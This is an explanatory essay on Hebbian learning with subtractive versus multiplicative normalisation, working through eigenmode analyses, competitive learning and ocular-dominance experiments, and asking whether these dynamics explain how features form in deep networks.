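# Hebbian learning with subtractive normalisation as a model of how features form in deep networks, and where the comparison fails

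## The two kinds of learning and the proposed comparison

Hebbian learning is a family of rules for how connections between nerve cells change with use. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the cell at one end repeatedly helps to fire the cell at the other. Neuroscientists use such rules to explain how cells in a developing brain become specialised. A cell in the visual cortex, for instance, may begin with inputs from both eyes and end up responding to only one. Models of this change often add subtractive normalisation, which keeps the total strength of the cell's inputs fixed by subtracting the same amount from every connection.

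Deep networks, the systems behind current AI, learn by gradient descent, which changes each connection in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Hebbian learning doesn't use a measured error, but both methods can start with weak, disordered connections and produce parts that respond to particular things. This similarity raises the question of whether Hebbian learning explains how features form in deep networks.

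### Units, layers and features

Both kinds of model start from the same simplified nerve cell, the unit. A unit receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the activities of its inputs. It multiplies each by a weight, which stands for the strength of that connection, and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or y = w·x for short.

If a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and both inputs are 1, its output is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. With a negative weight, a positive input lowers the output. Artificial networks usually pass this weighted sum through a further function, the simplest of which replaces negative values with zero. The simplest Hebbian models omit this step. A layer is a set of units that receive inputs from the same source. A deep network is a stack of layers, each taking the outputs of the layer below as its inputs.

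*Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) gives the neuroscientist's definition of a cell's receptive field as the region of possible stimuli that selectively changes the cell's activity. In a model, a unit's receptive field is the set of inputs it responds to, with their weights. A unit with large weights from the left eye and none from the right has a left-eye receptive field.

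A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units of the image classifier InceptionV1 and found families of curve detectors, in which each unit responds to curves at a different angle. They traced the weights that produce these detectors, mostly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. But they also found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. They therefore define a feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activities across a layer, which may or may not correspond to a single unit.

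That definition is provisional. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that "feature" is hard to define, and uses the term for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists the idea that features are directions among the field's core hypotheses. The loose definition matters for any comparison with the brain models, because those models describe what happens to a single cell, while the closest counterpart to that cell in a deep network may be spread over hundreds of units.

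### The Hebbian rule and why it runs away

The plain Hebbian rule changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends:

Δw = η y x

Here Δw is the change in the weights and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The rule uses only information available at the connection itself, so it requires no target and no backward pass through the network. This is its main attraction in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) and for most people who want a learning rule that a brain could plausibly run.

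Left alone, the rule is also useless, and two lines of algebra show why. Multiply the change by the weights themselves, then work out the new squared length of the weight vector:

w·Δw = η y (w·x) = η y²

|w + Δw|² = |w|² + 2η y² + η² y² |x|²

Neither of the added terms can be negative, so the weight vector gets longer every time the unit responds. A longer vector produces a larger response to the same input, which lengthens the vector further. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2025) makes the same point for a whole layer and calls Hebbian learning "always expansive". *Hebbian natural abstractions mathematical foundations*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, plots this growth for a unit with two weights, which explode over 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

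So every usable Hebbian model adds some limit. This can be subtractive normalisation or multiplicative normalisation, which shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. The choice between them matters a good deal because of what the learning rule does with correlations.

### Correlations, and a cell with two inputs

A single input pattern tells us little about where the weights will end up. If they change slowly, though, we can average the rule over many patterns. Substituting y = w·x gives

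average Δw = η C w,

where C is the correlation matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢ times xⱼ. It records how strongly each pair of inputs is active together. (When the inputs average zero, this is what statisticians call the covariance matrix.) The long-run course of learning now depends on C alone, and the way to read C is through its eigenvectors: the patterns of weights that multiplication by C stretches or shrinks without otherwise altering. The factor by which it stretches a pattern is that pattern's eigenvalue.

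For example, a cell might have one input from each eye, each with an average square of 1. The product of the two inputs might average 0.6, since both eyes look at much the same scene. The rows of C are then (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). If many moments of activity are plotted as points, with the left eye on one axis and the right eye on the other, they form an elongated cloud tilted along the diagonal. The two eigenvectors of C lie along the long and short axes of that cloud, and theorists call these patterns modes. The long axis is the common mode, (1, 1), in which both weights rise together, with eigenvalue 1.6. The short axis is the difference mode, (1, −1), in which one weight rises as the other falls, with eigenvalue 0.4.

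Each mode grows exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. If the cell starts with weights of 0.6 for the left eye and 0.4 for the right, the common mode has an amplitude of 0.5 and the difference mode 0.1. After two units of time (with η absorbed into the time unit), the common part has grown to about 12.27 and the difference part to about 0.22, giving weights of about 12.49 and 12.04. The left eye's weight was 50 per cent larger than the right's at the start and is now less than 4 per cent larger.

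The plain rule has therefore made the cell more evenly binocular, the opposite of what the theory was supposed to explain. Correlation drives growth, but here it increases the sum of the two eyes' weights faster than the difference between them. Subtractive normalisation holds the sum fixed, so only the difference can grow, and over the same time the weights go to 0.72 and 0.28.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, does not have this effect, because it lowers both growth rates by the same amount and so preserves their order. *Hebbian natural abstractions mathematical foundations* adds this kind of decay, sets the average change to zero, and concludes that the weights settle on the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. The post is right about the direction, but fixed decay controls runaway growth less reliably than the post suggests. In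 a linear unit, it balances growth only if it exactly equals the leading eigenvalue. If the decay is smaller, the leading mode still grows without limit, and if it is larger, all the weights shrink towards zero. A rule from the computer scientist Erkki Oja avoids this problem by using a decay that strengthens as the unit's output rises.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Gradient descent begins from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on its task. For each weight, one asks how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers it. For the weights into a single unit the result is

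Δw = η δ x,

where δ, the error signal, is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's summed input. Put simply, δ is positive if a larger sum would reduce the loss and negative if a smaller one would.

The formula has the same form as the Hebbian rule, with δ in place of y, but this substitution can reverse the direction of a weight change. The earlier unit, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and both inputs at 1, has output y = 1. If the correct answer was 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error, δ is −0.5 and both weights fall, whereas the Hebbian rule would raise them.

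For a unit in the last layer, δ follows directly from the mismatch between output and target. A unit in an earlier layer has no target, so backpropagation computes its δ from the error signals of the units it feeds. It multiplies each signal by the weight of the connection between the two units, adds the results, and scales the total by how sensitive the earlier unit's output currently is to its summed input. Repeating this layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, gives every unit an error signal. A weight's change therefore depends on weights and errors far away from it, and neuroscientists have long doubted that brains can arrange this. Koplow and colleagues judge that there is not yet strong evidence that the brain runs any form of gradient descent.

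Still, one can write Hebbian learning as gradient descent. In Columbia University's *Problem Set* for students of theoretical neuroscience, they descend the gradient of E = −½ wᵀCw, which gives exactly the averaged Hebbian rule. Miconi (2021), in *Hebbian learning with gradients*, uses the same idea in practice, choosing losses whose gradients make standard deep-learning software carry out the plain Hebbian rule or Oja's. The product wᵀCw is the unit's average squared output, so the loss E falls whenever the unit responds more strongly, whatever it responds to. E has no minimum, so descending it produces the same runaway growth in the weights. This algebra does not show whether a network behaves in a Hebbian way while descending the loss of a real task, such as naming objects or predicting words.

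### The residual stream

In the plain stack of layers described so far, each layer receives only the output of the one before it. Most current language models use a different design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms of a residual stream, a vector for each word or word-fragment in the text that begins as a numerical code for that fragment. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of weights, computes something, and adds the result back through another set. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting code and everything the earlier layers have added.

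Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. A layer near the end can therefore read what a layer near the start wrote. Layers can avoid interfering with one another by using different directions in the stream, but directions are scarce. A single layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the units that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. This scarcity is a possible source of competition, but it differs from the fixed total of weight on which the Hebbian argument depends.

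### The comparison, part by part

In its full form, the proposed comparison claims that something in a deep network corresponds to each of four steps in the Hebbian model. First, correlations among the inputs make weights grow. Second, a limit on total weight makes the inputs compete, since one input can gain only what another loses. Third, this competition continues until weights reach their highest or lowest allowed values (saturation), which segregates the inputs, so a unit that began with a mixture ends up responding to one group. Fourth, each layer learns from inputs that the layer below has already sorted.

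| Part | In the Hebbian model | Candidate counterpart in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by correlation | Weights grow with the product of input and output activity | The gradient update, the product of input activity and error signal |
| Limit on total weight | Subtractive normalisation | Weight decay, or combinations of weights that training leaves unchanged |
| Saturation | Weights stop at a fixed ceiling or floor | An error signal that fades as the loss falls, or units whose response flattens |
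| Segregation | Each cell comes to serve one group of inputs, such as one eye | Units, parallel branches or directions in the residual stream that come to carry separate features |
| Passage between layers | A later layer learns from the correlations in an earlier layer's activity | Later features assembled from earlier ones, or carried forward in the residual stream |

These parts can fail separately. The curve detectors described by Olah and colleagues are clearly built from features in earlier layers, but that would be true whether or not competition for a fixed total weight had produced them. A network might also separate its features because the task requires it, without any limit on weights contributing. Finding the end state from the right-hand column in a trained network is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism in the middle column.

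### Why people draw the comparison

Neuroscientists observe Hebbian changes at synapses and often take them as indirect evidence that the brain does not learn by reducing a global error. This inference assumes that the two kinds of learning change connections in distinguishable ways. Koplow and colleagues dispute that assumption, showing that with weight decay, gradient updates can come to look Hebbian as learning converges.

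Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a different worry. Sam and Jan, who began the LessWrong series on "Hebbian natural abstractions", use trees as an example. If we want an AI to care about trees, it needs a concept of a tree that matches ours, and nobody knows how to write that concept down. People share it without effort. If they do so because the world and a simple learning rule together make any learner form the concept, an AI might acquire it too. Olah and colleagues offered a related conjecture, which they labelled speculative, that similar features form across different networks and tasks.

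The evidence since then has been mixed. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a team at the university revisiting a well-known claim from MIT that the internal representations of AI models grow more alike as the models grow more capable. The team questioned what the similarity scores meant and found a more complicated picture. *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, accepts that similar learners under similar pressures often reach similar concepts but argues that the agreement may be fragile. Its main example is an image classifier that labels an apple correctly until someone adds a barely visible pattern, and then labels it a toaster. Classifiers trained to give the same answer at several image resolutions are much harder to fool in this way, and the changes that do fool them make sense to people. For example, getting such a classifier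 to label an elephant a dinosaur requires colouring the elephant green and adding spikes.

Both sorts of classifier in that example learned from photographs of the same world, but only one acquired concepts that held up. Shared data is evidently not enough, and the details of the learner matter too. That is a good reason to care whether brains and deep networks learn by similar dynamics.

No published work appears to make the whole comparison, including subtractive normalisation. Koplow and colleagues come nearest, but they study weight decay as the limit on weights, as does the "Hebbian natural abstractions" series. *Serendipitous connections*, an essay that describes the brain's main pathway for recognising objects as a kind of residual stream, includes neither a Hebbian rule nor a limit on weights. The other relevant results come from theorists of the developing visual system, mathematicians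 who study gradient descent in simplified networks, and interpretability researchers who take trained models apart. These groups seldom cite one another, so the comparison has to be put together from their separate results.

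## How subtractive normalisation makes inputs compete

Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 model, the first Hebbian model of how the visual cortex organises itself, held each cell's total input weight fixed. Such a limit stops runaway growth, but it also affects which inputs a cell keeps. Miller and MacKay (1994) found in *The Role of Constraints in Hebbian Learning* that the outcome depends on how the rule enforces the limit. Correlated inputs end up sharing the cell under multiplicative normalisation, whereas subtractive normalisation drives some input weights to the maximum and almost all the others to zero.

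### Two ways to hold the total fixed

The analysis starts from the averaged Hebbian rule, written for continuous time:

dw/dt = Cw

Here dw/dt is the rate at which the weights change, and C is the correlation matrix. Multiplicative normalisation adds a term that removes the same fraction of every weight:

dw/dt = Cw − γ(w) w

Subtractive normalisation removes the same amount from every weight:

dw/dt = Cw − ε(w) n, where n = (1, 1, …, 1)

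Both γ and ε are single numbers that change as the weights change, always taking whatever value keeps the total constant. For the subtractive rule, the total is n·w, so n·dw/dt has to be zero. Taking the dot product of the equation with n and solving for ε gives

ε = n·Cw / n·n.

The numerator of this fraction is the total growth that the Hebbian rule alone would produce, and the denominator is the number of inputs, so ε is the average growth per input. Each weight changes by its own Hebbian growth minus this average. The inputs therefore compete, because a weight that the Hebbian rule alone would strengthen by less than the average now shrinks.

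The same reasoning for the multiplicative rule gives γ = n·Cw / n·w. Miller and MacKay also studied a version that conserves the sum of the squared weights, for which γ = w·Cw / w·w.

The two-eye cell shows the difference. If the correlation between the eyes is 0.4 instead of the earlier 0.6, the rows of C are (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). The left eye starts with a weight of 0.55 and the right with 0.45, so the Hebbian growth rates are 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.73 for the left eye and 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.45 = 0.67 for the right.

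The subtractive rule removes the average, 0.70, from both growth rates, so the left weight rises at a rate of 0.03 and the right weight falls at 0.03. The multiplicative rule, with γ = 1.40, removes 0.77 from the left and 0.63 from the right, so the left weight falls at 0.04 and the right weight rises at 0.04. Before normalisation, the left eye's connection grows faster under both rules, but the multiplicative rule deducts more from a larger weight, and here the extra deduction exceeds the extra growth.

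### Subtraction as a projection

Substituting the formula for ε into the subtractive rule turns the whole thing into a product of matrices:

dw/dt = PCw, where P = I − nnᵀ / n·n

The matrix I leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and nnᵀ is a square table filled with ones. Multiplying a list by P therefore subtracts the list's average from each entry. Multiplying by P again changes nothing, because the average is already zero. A matrix with this property is called a projection. All the weight patterns with a given total lie on a flat surface, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. P removes the part of the Hebbian growth that would move the weights off that surface.

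The product PC is awkward to analyse because it is generally not symmetric, so its modes need not be at right angles to one another. Columbia University's problem set, which takes students through this derivation, gets round the difficulty by splitting the weights into their average, w̄, and their deviations from it, Pw:

w = Pw + w̄n

Putting this into the subtractive rule gives

dw/dt = PCPw + w̄PCn.

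The matrix PCP is symmetric, and its modes describe how the weights develop. The common mode, n, has an eigenvalue of zero because P turns n into the zero vector. Any mode of C whose weights already sum to zero is also a mode of PCP, with the same eigenvalue. The remaining modes of C are altered so that their weights also sum to zero. Any remaining growth therefore transfers weight from some inputs to others.

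The other term, w̄PCn, is a constant push, since w̄ cannot change while the total is fixed. It is zero in the two-eye example, where both inputs have a summed correlation of 1.4, but not when some inputs are better correlated with the rest. Suppose three inputs lie in a row, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.1 between the two ends. Their summed correlations are 1.6, 2.0 and 1.6, so the push favours the middle input. Yet the fastest-growing mode of PCP, with eigenvalue 0.9, strengthens one end at the expense of the other, while the mode that favours the middle has an eigenvalue of only 0.37.

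Which of these patterns prevails depends on how far the weights can change before they reach their limits. The push stays the same size, while a mode grows faster as it gets larger, so if the limits are distant, the push eventually matters little. If the limits are close to the starting weights, the push can make a mode win that would otherwise have lost, according to Columbia University's problem set. The largest eigenvalue of PCP is therefore a good but fallible guide to the outcome.

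### Where the weights settle

Miller and MacKay proved three theorems about where these rules lead. Under multiplicative normalisation, the weights settle on the principal eigenvector of C, the mode with the largest eigenvalue. To see why, treat the weights as a mixture of modes and let aₖ be the amplitude of mode k, with eigenvalue λₖ. Each amplitude then follows

daₖ/dt = (λₖ − γ) aₖ.

The same γ appears in each of these equations, so it does not affect the ratio between two amplitudes. Mode k shrinks relative to the leading mode as exp(−(λ₁ − λₖ)t), and eventually only the leading mode is left. This assumes that the starting weights contain some of the leading mode, that no weight reaches its upper or lower bound on the way, and that the leading mode is compatible with the limit. A rule that fixes the total at 1 cannot settle on a mode whose weights sum to zero, so such a mode grows until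 the bounds stop it.

Under subtractive normalisation, the weights have no stable resting place between the bounds if C has at least two positive eigenvalues. Suppose the weights have come to rest with none of them at a bound. Take two modes with positive eigenvalues, e₁ and e₂, each scaled to length 1. One can always mix them so that the weights of the mixture, v = ae₁ + be₂, sum to zero. Then

v·PCPv = v·Cv = a²λ₁ + b²λ₂.

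The right-hand side is positive, so PCP has at least one positive eigenvalue, and a small disturbance in the corresponding mode grows. This condition is easy to meet. When C contains average products of input activities, it fails only if every input is a scaled copy of a single signal.

The remaining theorem describes where the weights stop instead: all of them, or all but one, end at the ceiling or the floor. Consider two weights, i and j, that both lie between the bounds, and transfer a little weight from j to i. The quantity that decides whether the transfer will continue is

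Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ,

which equals the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)². It is positive unless the two inputs are always identical, so any small imbalance between them grows until one of them saturates. At most one weight can escape this, and it does so when the total is not a whole number of ceilings. With a total of 2.5 and a ceiling of 1, two weights end at 1, one at 0.5 and the rest at 0.

Without an upper bound on each weight, the transfers would continue until a single input held the entire total. Wiskott and Sejnowski (1998), in *Constrained Optimization for Neural Map Formation*, call the result a point receptive field. Real cells keep many inputs, so modellers impose a bound. Their choice of bound sets how many inputs survive (the total divided by the bound), and the correlations determine which ones. Finding the same process in an artificial network therefore requires finding something that limits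 each weight as well as something that fixes the total.

Enforcing the bounds in a simulation also causes a problem, because resetting weights above the ceiling to the ceiling and weights below zero to zero changes their total. One fix is to rescale the weights that are still free until the total is right again. According to Columbia University's problem set, which suggests this fix, it "starts to get klugy" but doesn't change the results much. Wiskott and Sejnowski found similar shortcuts in published models of the visual system. Some models also freeze a weight permanently once it reaches a bound, with little apparent effect on the final pattern.

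*Hebbian Inspecificity in the Oja Model* (2008) describes the end state geometrically. If each weight runs along one edge of a many-dimensional cube, subtractive normalisation sends the weights to a corner, typically the one closest to the second eigenvector of C. This description fits when the leading eigenvector is close to the common mode, which subtraction removes. The paper also mentions simulations that updated the weights one input pattern at a time, with no averaging. In these, the weights sometimes ended in a nearby corner, more often when some of the learning reached the wrong connections, but the expected corner remained the most common at every error rate.

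### The two-eye cell from start to finish

The two-eye cell has only two modes, so we can trace its full development. Its weights are limited to between 0 and 1 and again start at 0.55 and 0.45, and its inputs have a correlation of 0.4. The common mode grows at a rate of 1.4 and the difference mode at 0.6.

The subtractive rule freezes the common mode, so the weights always add up to 1. The difference between them starts at 0.1 and grows as

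0.1 × exp(0.6t).

It reaches 1 at about t = 3.8, when the left weight hits the ceiling and the right weight hits the floor. The final weights are (1, 0). If the right eye had started ahead by the same margin, they would have been (0, 1).

Under the multiplicative rule, γ is 1.4, which exactly cancels the growth of the common mode. It also reduces the growth rate of the difference mode from 0.6 to −0.8, so the difference shrinks as

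0.1 × exp(−0.8t).

By t = 3.8 it has fallen below 0.005, and the weights are approaching (0.5, 0.5).

For any correlation c between the eyes, the common mode's eigenvalue is 1 + c and the difference mode's is 1 − c. The difference grows at the rate 1 − c under subtractive normalisation and at (1 − c) − (1 + c) = −2c under multiplicative normalisation. The table shows the results for four correlations, all from the same starting weights.

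| Correlation between the eyes | Growth rate of the difference, subtractive | Final weights, subtractive | Growth rate of the difference, multiplicative | Final weights, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (1, 0) at t ≈ 23 | −1.8 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | (1, 0) at t ≈ 3.8 | −0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | 1.0 | (1, 0) at t ≈ 2.3 | 0 | (0.55, 0.45), unchanged |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | (1, 0) at t ≈ 1.9 | 0.4 | (1, 0) at t ≈ 5.8 |

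With a correlation of −0.2, the eyes tend to be active at different times and the difference mode already grows faster than the sum mode, so both rules segregate the inputs. The rules give different results when the correlation is positive, as it normally is between two open eyes. Subtractive normalisation still segregates the inputs at a correlation of 0.9, though slowly, and fails only when the two eyes carry identical signals.

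Subtractive and divisive normalisation both keep the total weight constant, so we cannot tell which one a real cell uses from a constant total alone. *Burst-Time-Dependent Plasticity Robustly Guides ON/OFF Segregation in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* models a relay station between the eye and the cortex. It cites an experiment in which the total number and strength of the connections onto a developing cell stayed the same. The experiment supports a fixed total, but the paper chose subtraction because its model needed weights to compete, which they do under subtraction and not under division.

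### Graded and sharpened receptive fields

With more than two inputs, multiplicative and subtractive normalisation also produce receptive fields of different shapes. Miller and MacKay simulated cells with inputs arranged on a 13 × 13 grid. Multiplicative normalisation produced a graded field, in which most of the mutually correlated inputs kept some weight, while subtractive normalisation produced a sharpened field, confined to a subset of the most strongly correlated inputs.

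The theorems explain both shapes. When every correlation is positive, all the weights in the leading mode of C have the same sign. Inputs with many well-correlated neighbours get large weights, and inputs near the edge get small ones. Under multiplicative normalisation, the weights converge to this graded pattern. Subtractive normalisation removes what the inputs have in common and then amplifies the remaining differences until the weights saturate, so the gradations disappear.

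The ceiling determines how severe the sharpening is. Suppose the 169 weights of such a grid start with an average of 1 and the ceiling is 4, as Columbia University's problem set proposes. If the weights move as far as they can, 42 reach the ceiling, one stays at 1, and the other 126 drop to zero. The cell loses about three-quarters of its inputs, even though the plain Hebbian rule would have strengthened all of them.

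Miller and MacKay point out that under subtractive normalisation, patterns other than the principal eigenvector of the input correlation matrix C often dominate the final state, so the resulting field is not simply a cleaner version of the one that multiplicative normalisation produces. If a network's weights lined up with the principal eigenvector, that would therefore be evidence of Hebbian growth with a multiplicative limit, and some evidence against a subtractive one.

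### Limits on incoming and outgoing weights

So far the fixed total has covered the weights coming into one cell, which makes inputs compete for that cell. A model can also fix the total of the weights going out from one input. Cells then compete for the input, because when an eye's connection to one cell strengthens, its connections to others have to weaken. Miller and MacKay's analysis applies to both kinds of limit.

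Two cells each receive input from both eyes, the correlation between the eyes is again 0.4, and neither cell influences the other. If only each cell's total incoming weight is fixed, the cells segregate independently. Both may keep only their left-eye connections, which leaves the right eye with none.

Now fix only the outgoing totals, by subtraction. Let u stand for A's weights minus B's. Whatever the left eye's connection to A gains, its connection to B loses, and the same holds for the right eye. The algebra then reduces to

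du/dt = Cu,

which is the plain Hebbian rule again, applied to the difference between the cells. The pattern in which A gains weight from both eyes grows at 1.4. The pattern in which A gains the left eye and B gains the right grows at only 0.6. Unless the starting weights lean heavily towards the second pattern, one cell captures both eyes and the other is left with nothing.

When the total weight into each cell and the total weight from each eye are both fixed at 1, cell A can strengthen its connection from the left eye only by weakening its connection from the right, and cell B must do the reverse. The only pattern of weights that can still grow has one cell favouring the left eye and the other favouring the right.

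Wiskott and Sejnowski use both limits in their main example, a model of how the retina connects to the tectum, a visual area in the brains of fish and amphibians. If the weights coming into a tectal cell add up to more than 1, the model subtracts the excess equally from all of them, and it does the same for the weights leaving each retinal cell. They also considered fixing only the total of all the weights in such a network. In that case, if neighbouring cells in both layers tend to be active together, a single surviving connection best satisfies the Hebbian rule. Separate limits for every input and every cell produce an orderly map, in which neighbouring inputs connect to neighbouring cells.

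*Synapse-type-specific competitive Hebbian learning forms functional recurrent networks* uses multiplicative normalisation to give the excitatory and inhibitory connections onto a cell separate fixed totals, so excitatory inputs compete only with one another, as do inhibitory inputs. The states in which the weights stop changing are again built from eigenvectors, but of a modified correlation matrix that includes the inhibitory inputs with their signs reversed.

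These differences matter for the comparison with deep networks because a limit on a whole layer's weights doesn't necessarily make the inputs to each unit compete. The layer could stay within the limit if some units became stronger and others became inactive, while each remaining unit kept its original mixture of inputs.

### When only the winning cell learns

Miller and MacKay's theorems assume that every input pattern changes the cell's weights. In competitive learning, each pattern changes only the weights of the unit that responds to it most strongly. The patterns that shape a unit therefore change as the units learn, so the theorems do not apply. *The Role of Weight Normalization in Competitive Learning* (Goodhill and Barrow, 1994) analyses a case simple enough to solve without them.

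The model has two units, each with two non-negative weights, so an arrow can represent each unit's weights. An arrow at 0° puts all the weight on the right-hand input, and an arrow at 90° puts it all on the left-hand input. The input patterns are also arrows, all the same length and spread evenly between 0° and 90°. After each pattern, the winning unit adds a small multiple of that pattern to its weights, then restores the sum of its weights by either dividing both by the same number or subtracting the same amount from both.

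With division, the units settle at 22.5° and 67.5°, each in the middle of the half of the patterns it captures. With subtraction, they move to 0° and 90°, where each is connected to only one input. Goodhill and Barrow say that division represents "typical" inputs and subtraction "extreme" ones.

Under division, a unit turns towards each pattern it wins, so a unit at 20° that wins a pattern at 30° turns back towards the middle. Under subtraction, the way a unit turns depends only on which side of a fixed line the pattern falls. If the rule subtracts equally from both weights, that line is at 45°. A pattern at 30° falls to the right of it and so pushes a unit at 20° further towards 0°. Every pattern that this unit wins pushes it the same way, and it stops only when it reaches the axis.

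This result depends on subtracting roughly equal amounts from the two weights. If the amounts differ so much that the fixed line lies below 22.5° or above 67.5°, both units go to the same axis and one input loses all its connections. Goodhill and Barrow repeated the analysis with the sum of the squared weights held constant. The choice between division and subtraction still had a large effect, while which total they held constant had comparatively little.

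They then tested whether the same holds with many inputs, using a larger model in which a 32 × 32 array of units received signals from two simulated retinas with positively correlated activity. After 250,000 steps, the units had segregated by eye under subtraction, but under division neither eye strongly dominated any unit. Goodhill had earlier obtained segregation with division only by activating a small patch of one retina or the other at a time. This removes the positive correlation between the eyes, so his result is consistent with the two-eye example.

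### Nonlinear rules that segregate without subtraction

Multiplicative normalisation can segregate positively correlated inputs under some nonlinear Hebbian rules. The theorem that rules this out applies only to linear rules, in which doubling all the weights doubles the Hebbian growth.

Wiskott and Sejnowski had already explained how. Suppose each weight's Hebbian growth is also proportional to the weight itself:

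dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(Cw)ᵢ − γwᵢ

The limit here is multiplicative, with γ again chosen to keep the total constant. For the two-eye cell with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the growth terms are 0.55 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40 for the left eye and 0.45 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30 for the right. The rule then removes about 0.39 and 0.32. The left weight rises at a rate of 0.015 and the right weight falls at the same rate, so the leading eye pulls further ahead, as it did under subtraction. The larger weight still suffers the larger deduction, but now it also receives a boost in proportion to its size, and the two effects cancel. With the total fixed at 1, the difference d between the eyes changes as

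dd/dt = 2w₁w₂(1 − c)d,

which is positive for any correlation below 1. Growth slows as the smaller weight approaches zero, so this rule doesn't even need a ceiling or floor to stop it.

The agreement with subtraction follows from a change of variables, in which each weight wᵢ is written as vᵢ²/4. Weights with a fixed total lie on a flat surface, and the most direct way back to it after a small step is to subtract the same amount from every weight. In the new variables, the fixed total gives v a fixed length, so v lies on a sphere, and the most direct way back is to shrink every component by the same factor. Wiskott and Sejnowski show that the linear rule with subtraction and the nonlinear rule with multiplication both increase the same quantity, ½w·Cw, under the same limit on the total, but in different coordinates. The two rules therefore have the same resting points, although they may take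 different routes and can end at different resting points from the same start.

For this reason, Wiskott and Sejnowski think it is misleading to name the two kinds of behaviour after the two kinds of normalisation. They propose calling competition "hard" when one input, or a saturated group, ends up with all the weight, and "soft" when each input keeps a share. How the weights grow and how they are limited together determine which kind occurs.

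Elliott and Shadbolt (2002), in *Multiplicative Synaptic Normalization and a Nonlinear Hebb Rule Underlie a Neurotrophic Model*, found a biological model that works in this way. They regarded subtractive normalisation as biologically problematic, and had built their model partly to do without any imposed normalisation. In the model, a cell releases a limited supply of a growth factor, a chemical that sustains connections, and more active inputs take up more of it. Elliott and Kramer (2002), in *Coupling an aVLSI Neuromorphic Vision Chip to a Neurotrophic Model*, give the equation. For a single cell it has the form

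dsᵢ/dt = k sᵢ (fᵢR − 1),

where sᵢ is the number of connections from input i, R is the amount of growth factor the cell releases, fᵢ is the fraction of it that each of those connections takes up, and k is a rate.

The factor sᵢ makes growth proportional to an input's present strength. The fractions taken up by all the connections add up to 1, so adding the equations for all the inputs gives dS/dt = k(R − S), where S is the total number of connections. S therefore moves toward the supply, R. Elliott and Shadbolt showed that the model's competitive part is equivalent to a nonlinear Hebbian rule with multiplicative normalisation, which they call "emergent" because nobody built it into the model. The model still segregates positively correlated inputs.

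In *Developing Topography and Ocular Dominance Using two aVLSI Vision Sensors*, Elliott and Kramer then ran the model on signals from two electronic sensors that imitate retinas. Each sensor watched a white bar sweep across a dark screen, with one bar shifted relative to the other to imitate the slightly different views of two eyes. The model's cells formed clear regions for each sensor when the shift was half or three-quarters of the bar's width, but this segregation almost disappeared when there was no shift and both sensors saw practically the same thing.

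*An Analysis of Synaptic Normalization in a General Class of Hebbian Models* (Elliott, 2003) derived conditions under which a Hebbian model has resting points that allow it to segregate any inputs except perfectly correlated ones. Many combinations of growth rule and normalisation meet these conditions, and Elliott concluded that the failure of multiplicative normalisation in the standard linear model is "quite atypical". Segregation of correlated inputs is therefore poor evidence for subtraction in particular, although the analysis does not show which combination brains use.

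Gradient training might segregate correlated inputs without a step that subtracts an equal amount from every weight, provided that stronger connections grow faster. Tests for this competition in a deep network should therefore look for that difference in growth, not only for a subtractive step.

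## Evidence from the developing visual system

The connections from the two eyes to the visual cortex are the standard test of these models, because an experimenter can alter one eye's input without altering the other's. Signals from the two eyes pass through separate layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station, and then enter the cortex, mainly in its fourth layer. In an adult monkey, the two eyes' connections fill alternating bands, each about half a millimetre wide. Most cells in layer 4 respond to one eye only. Cells above and below them usually respond to both, but favour the eye whose band they lie over or under. Neuroscientists call these arrangements ocular dominance columns.

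### Closing one eye, or both

Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel began experimenting on this system in the early 1960s. They sewed shut the lids of one eye in young animals, which lets in about a third of the light but keeps the animal from seeing shapes with that eye. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) describes a monkey whose right eye they kept closed for 18 months, starting at two weeks of age. The great majority of its cortical cells then responded only to the left eye. LGN cells serving the closed eye had shrunk but still responded briskly, so the fault had to be in their connections to the cortex. A radioactive tracer confirmed this by showing that the open eye's bands in the cortex had widened and the closed eye's had narrowed to thin strips.

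The effect of closing one eye depended strongly on the monkey's age. Before six weeks, a few days of closure was enough to shift cortical responses toward the open eye. One animal had an eye closed from day 21 to day 30, and after four years with both eyes open, most of its cortical cells still did not respond to that eye. Closing an adult's eye had no such effect. When the experimenters opened the closed eye and closed the other at three weeks, cortical responses shifted almost completely to the newly opened eye, but the same swap at one year changed nothing.

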